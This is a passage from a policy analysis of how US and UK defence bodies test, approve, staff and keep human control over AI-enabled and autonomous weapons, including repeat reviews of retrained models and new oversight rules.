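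Where the network runs may also matter. If it ran at a headquarters and proposed targets for several weapons, people could disagree about whether it was part of a weapon system, and the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

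A newer American memo on systems that counter enemy drones sets a different test for repeat reviews, and it applies only to those systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version followed in November.

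This rule could save time when two services buy the same jammer, because one can use the other's results. It works less well for retrained software. Often the only way to find out whether retraining has created a new risk is to test the new version, so reviewers may need some test results before they can justify testing. Reviewers who read the rule cautiously would treat every retrained network as a material change until a regression test suggested otherwise.

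The memo also tells commanders to weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using the system, as Ukrainian developers do. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, approvers are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. These resemble narrow licences and could suit a retrained network well if somebody checks the conditions and stops the system when the approval expires.

Another new instruction covers software written with AI's help. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026 a person has had to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records would make it easier to trace a fault in the patrol vehicle to a particular dataset.

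### Who will do the work

Some American projects may not be ready to follow even the existing advice on monitoring. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their projects in an operational environment. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the projects continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers, and 10 projects are too few to represent the whole department. Still, developers who postpone the question may fail to build in the recording equipment that monitoring needs.

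The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps to teach staff the guidelines, was authorised to hire 10 people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and GAO found it was unlikely to fill the rest. The division does not test weapons, so this is only indirect evidence about testing capacity. But there could easily be more changes than a small staff can handle. If one in ten of the 300 projects retrained a model every month, that would make 360 retrained models a year, or more than one every working day.

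The Pentagon is also reorganising the people who develop, test and use drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a joint task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate committee's defence bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests.

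If testers and users work together, they can pass on battlefield problems within days. But a command whose purpose is to field drones rapidly would then also judge whether the drones were ready. Under the 2023 directive, the director of operational test and evaluation still approves the test plans for major programmes and for other programmes under that office's oversight. Many cheap drones may fall outside both groups.

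Every major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence has appointed its Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to the UK Defence Journal's summary of the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These officers will need staff who can judge test results, but JSP 936 acknowledges that the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI roles when it published the policy. Its cover note calls the policy an "aiming point" because many supporting tools were still in development, and asks teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the difficulties of putting the policy into practice.

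### Human control and the reliability of current models

The Pentagon's statements about fully autonomous weapons differ depending on whether they describe the present or the future. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the military revised without announcement in April 2026. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. It also suggests that the speed of war and enemies' use of AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

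A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is the department's account of current practice, but the 2023 directive permits weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. Whether the claim is true also depends on what counts as AI, since Patriot's automatic mode can fire unless an operator intervenes.

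The doctrine gives speed as a reason for full autonomy, but it acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines. Speed alone does not show that current models are reliable enough. Evidence of reliability would have to include how often a particular model chose the wrong target, in which conditions, and whether the results applied to the version in use.

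Senator Ruben Gallego is concerned that the department will make such evidence harder to obtain. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that rapidly rewriting the directive could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing, accelerated fielding or limited human judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the compressed timetable worried him. A quick revision could also help, for example by defining a substantial change or adding a rule for onboard learning.

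The memorandum that ordered the rewrite also bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). This protects availability, because a supplier cannot switch off a model during an operation. However, a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault might have to persuade the military to stop using the model, so the two would need an agreed way to report faults and act on them quickly.

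Congress may put some requirements into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill that would require ways for people to supervise and stop a weapon, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. With those records, testers could run a retrained network on the cases the earlier version had handled and see which choices changed, but they would still have to decide which choice was right.
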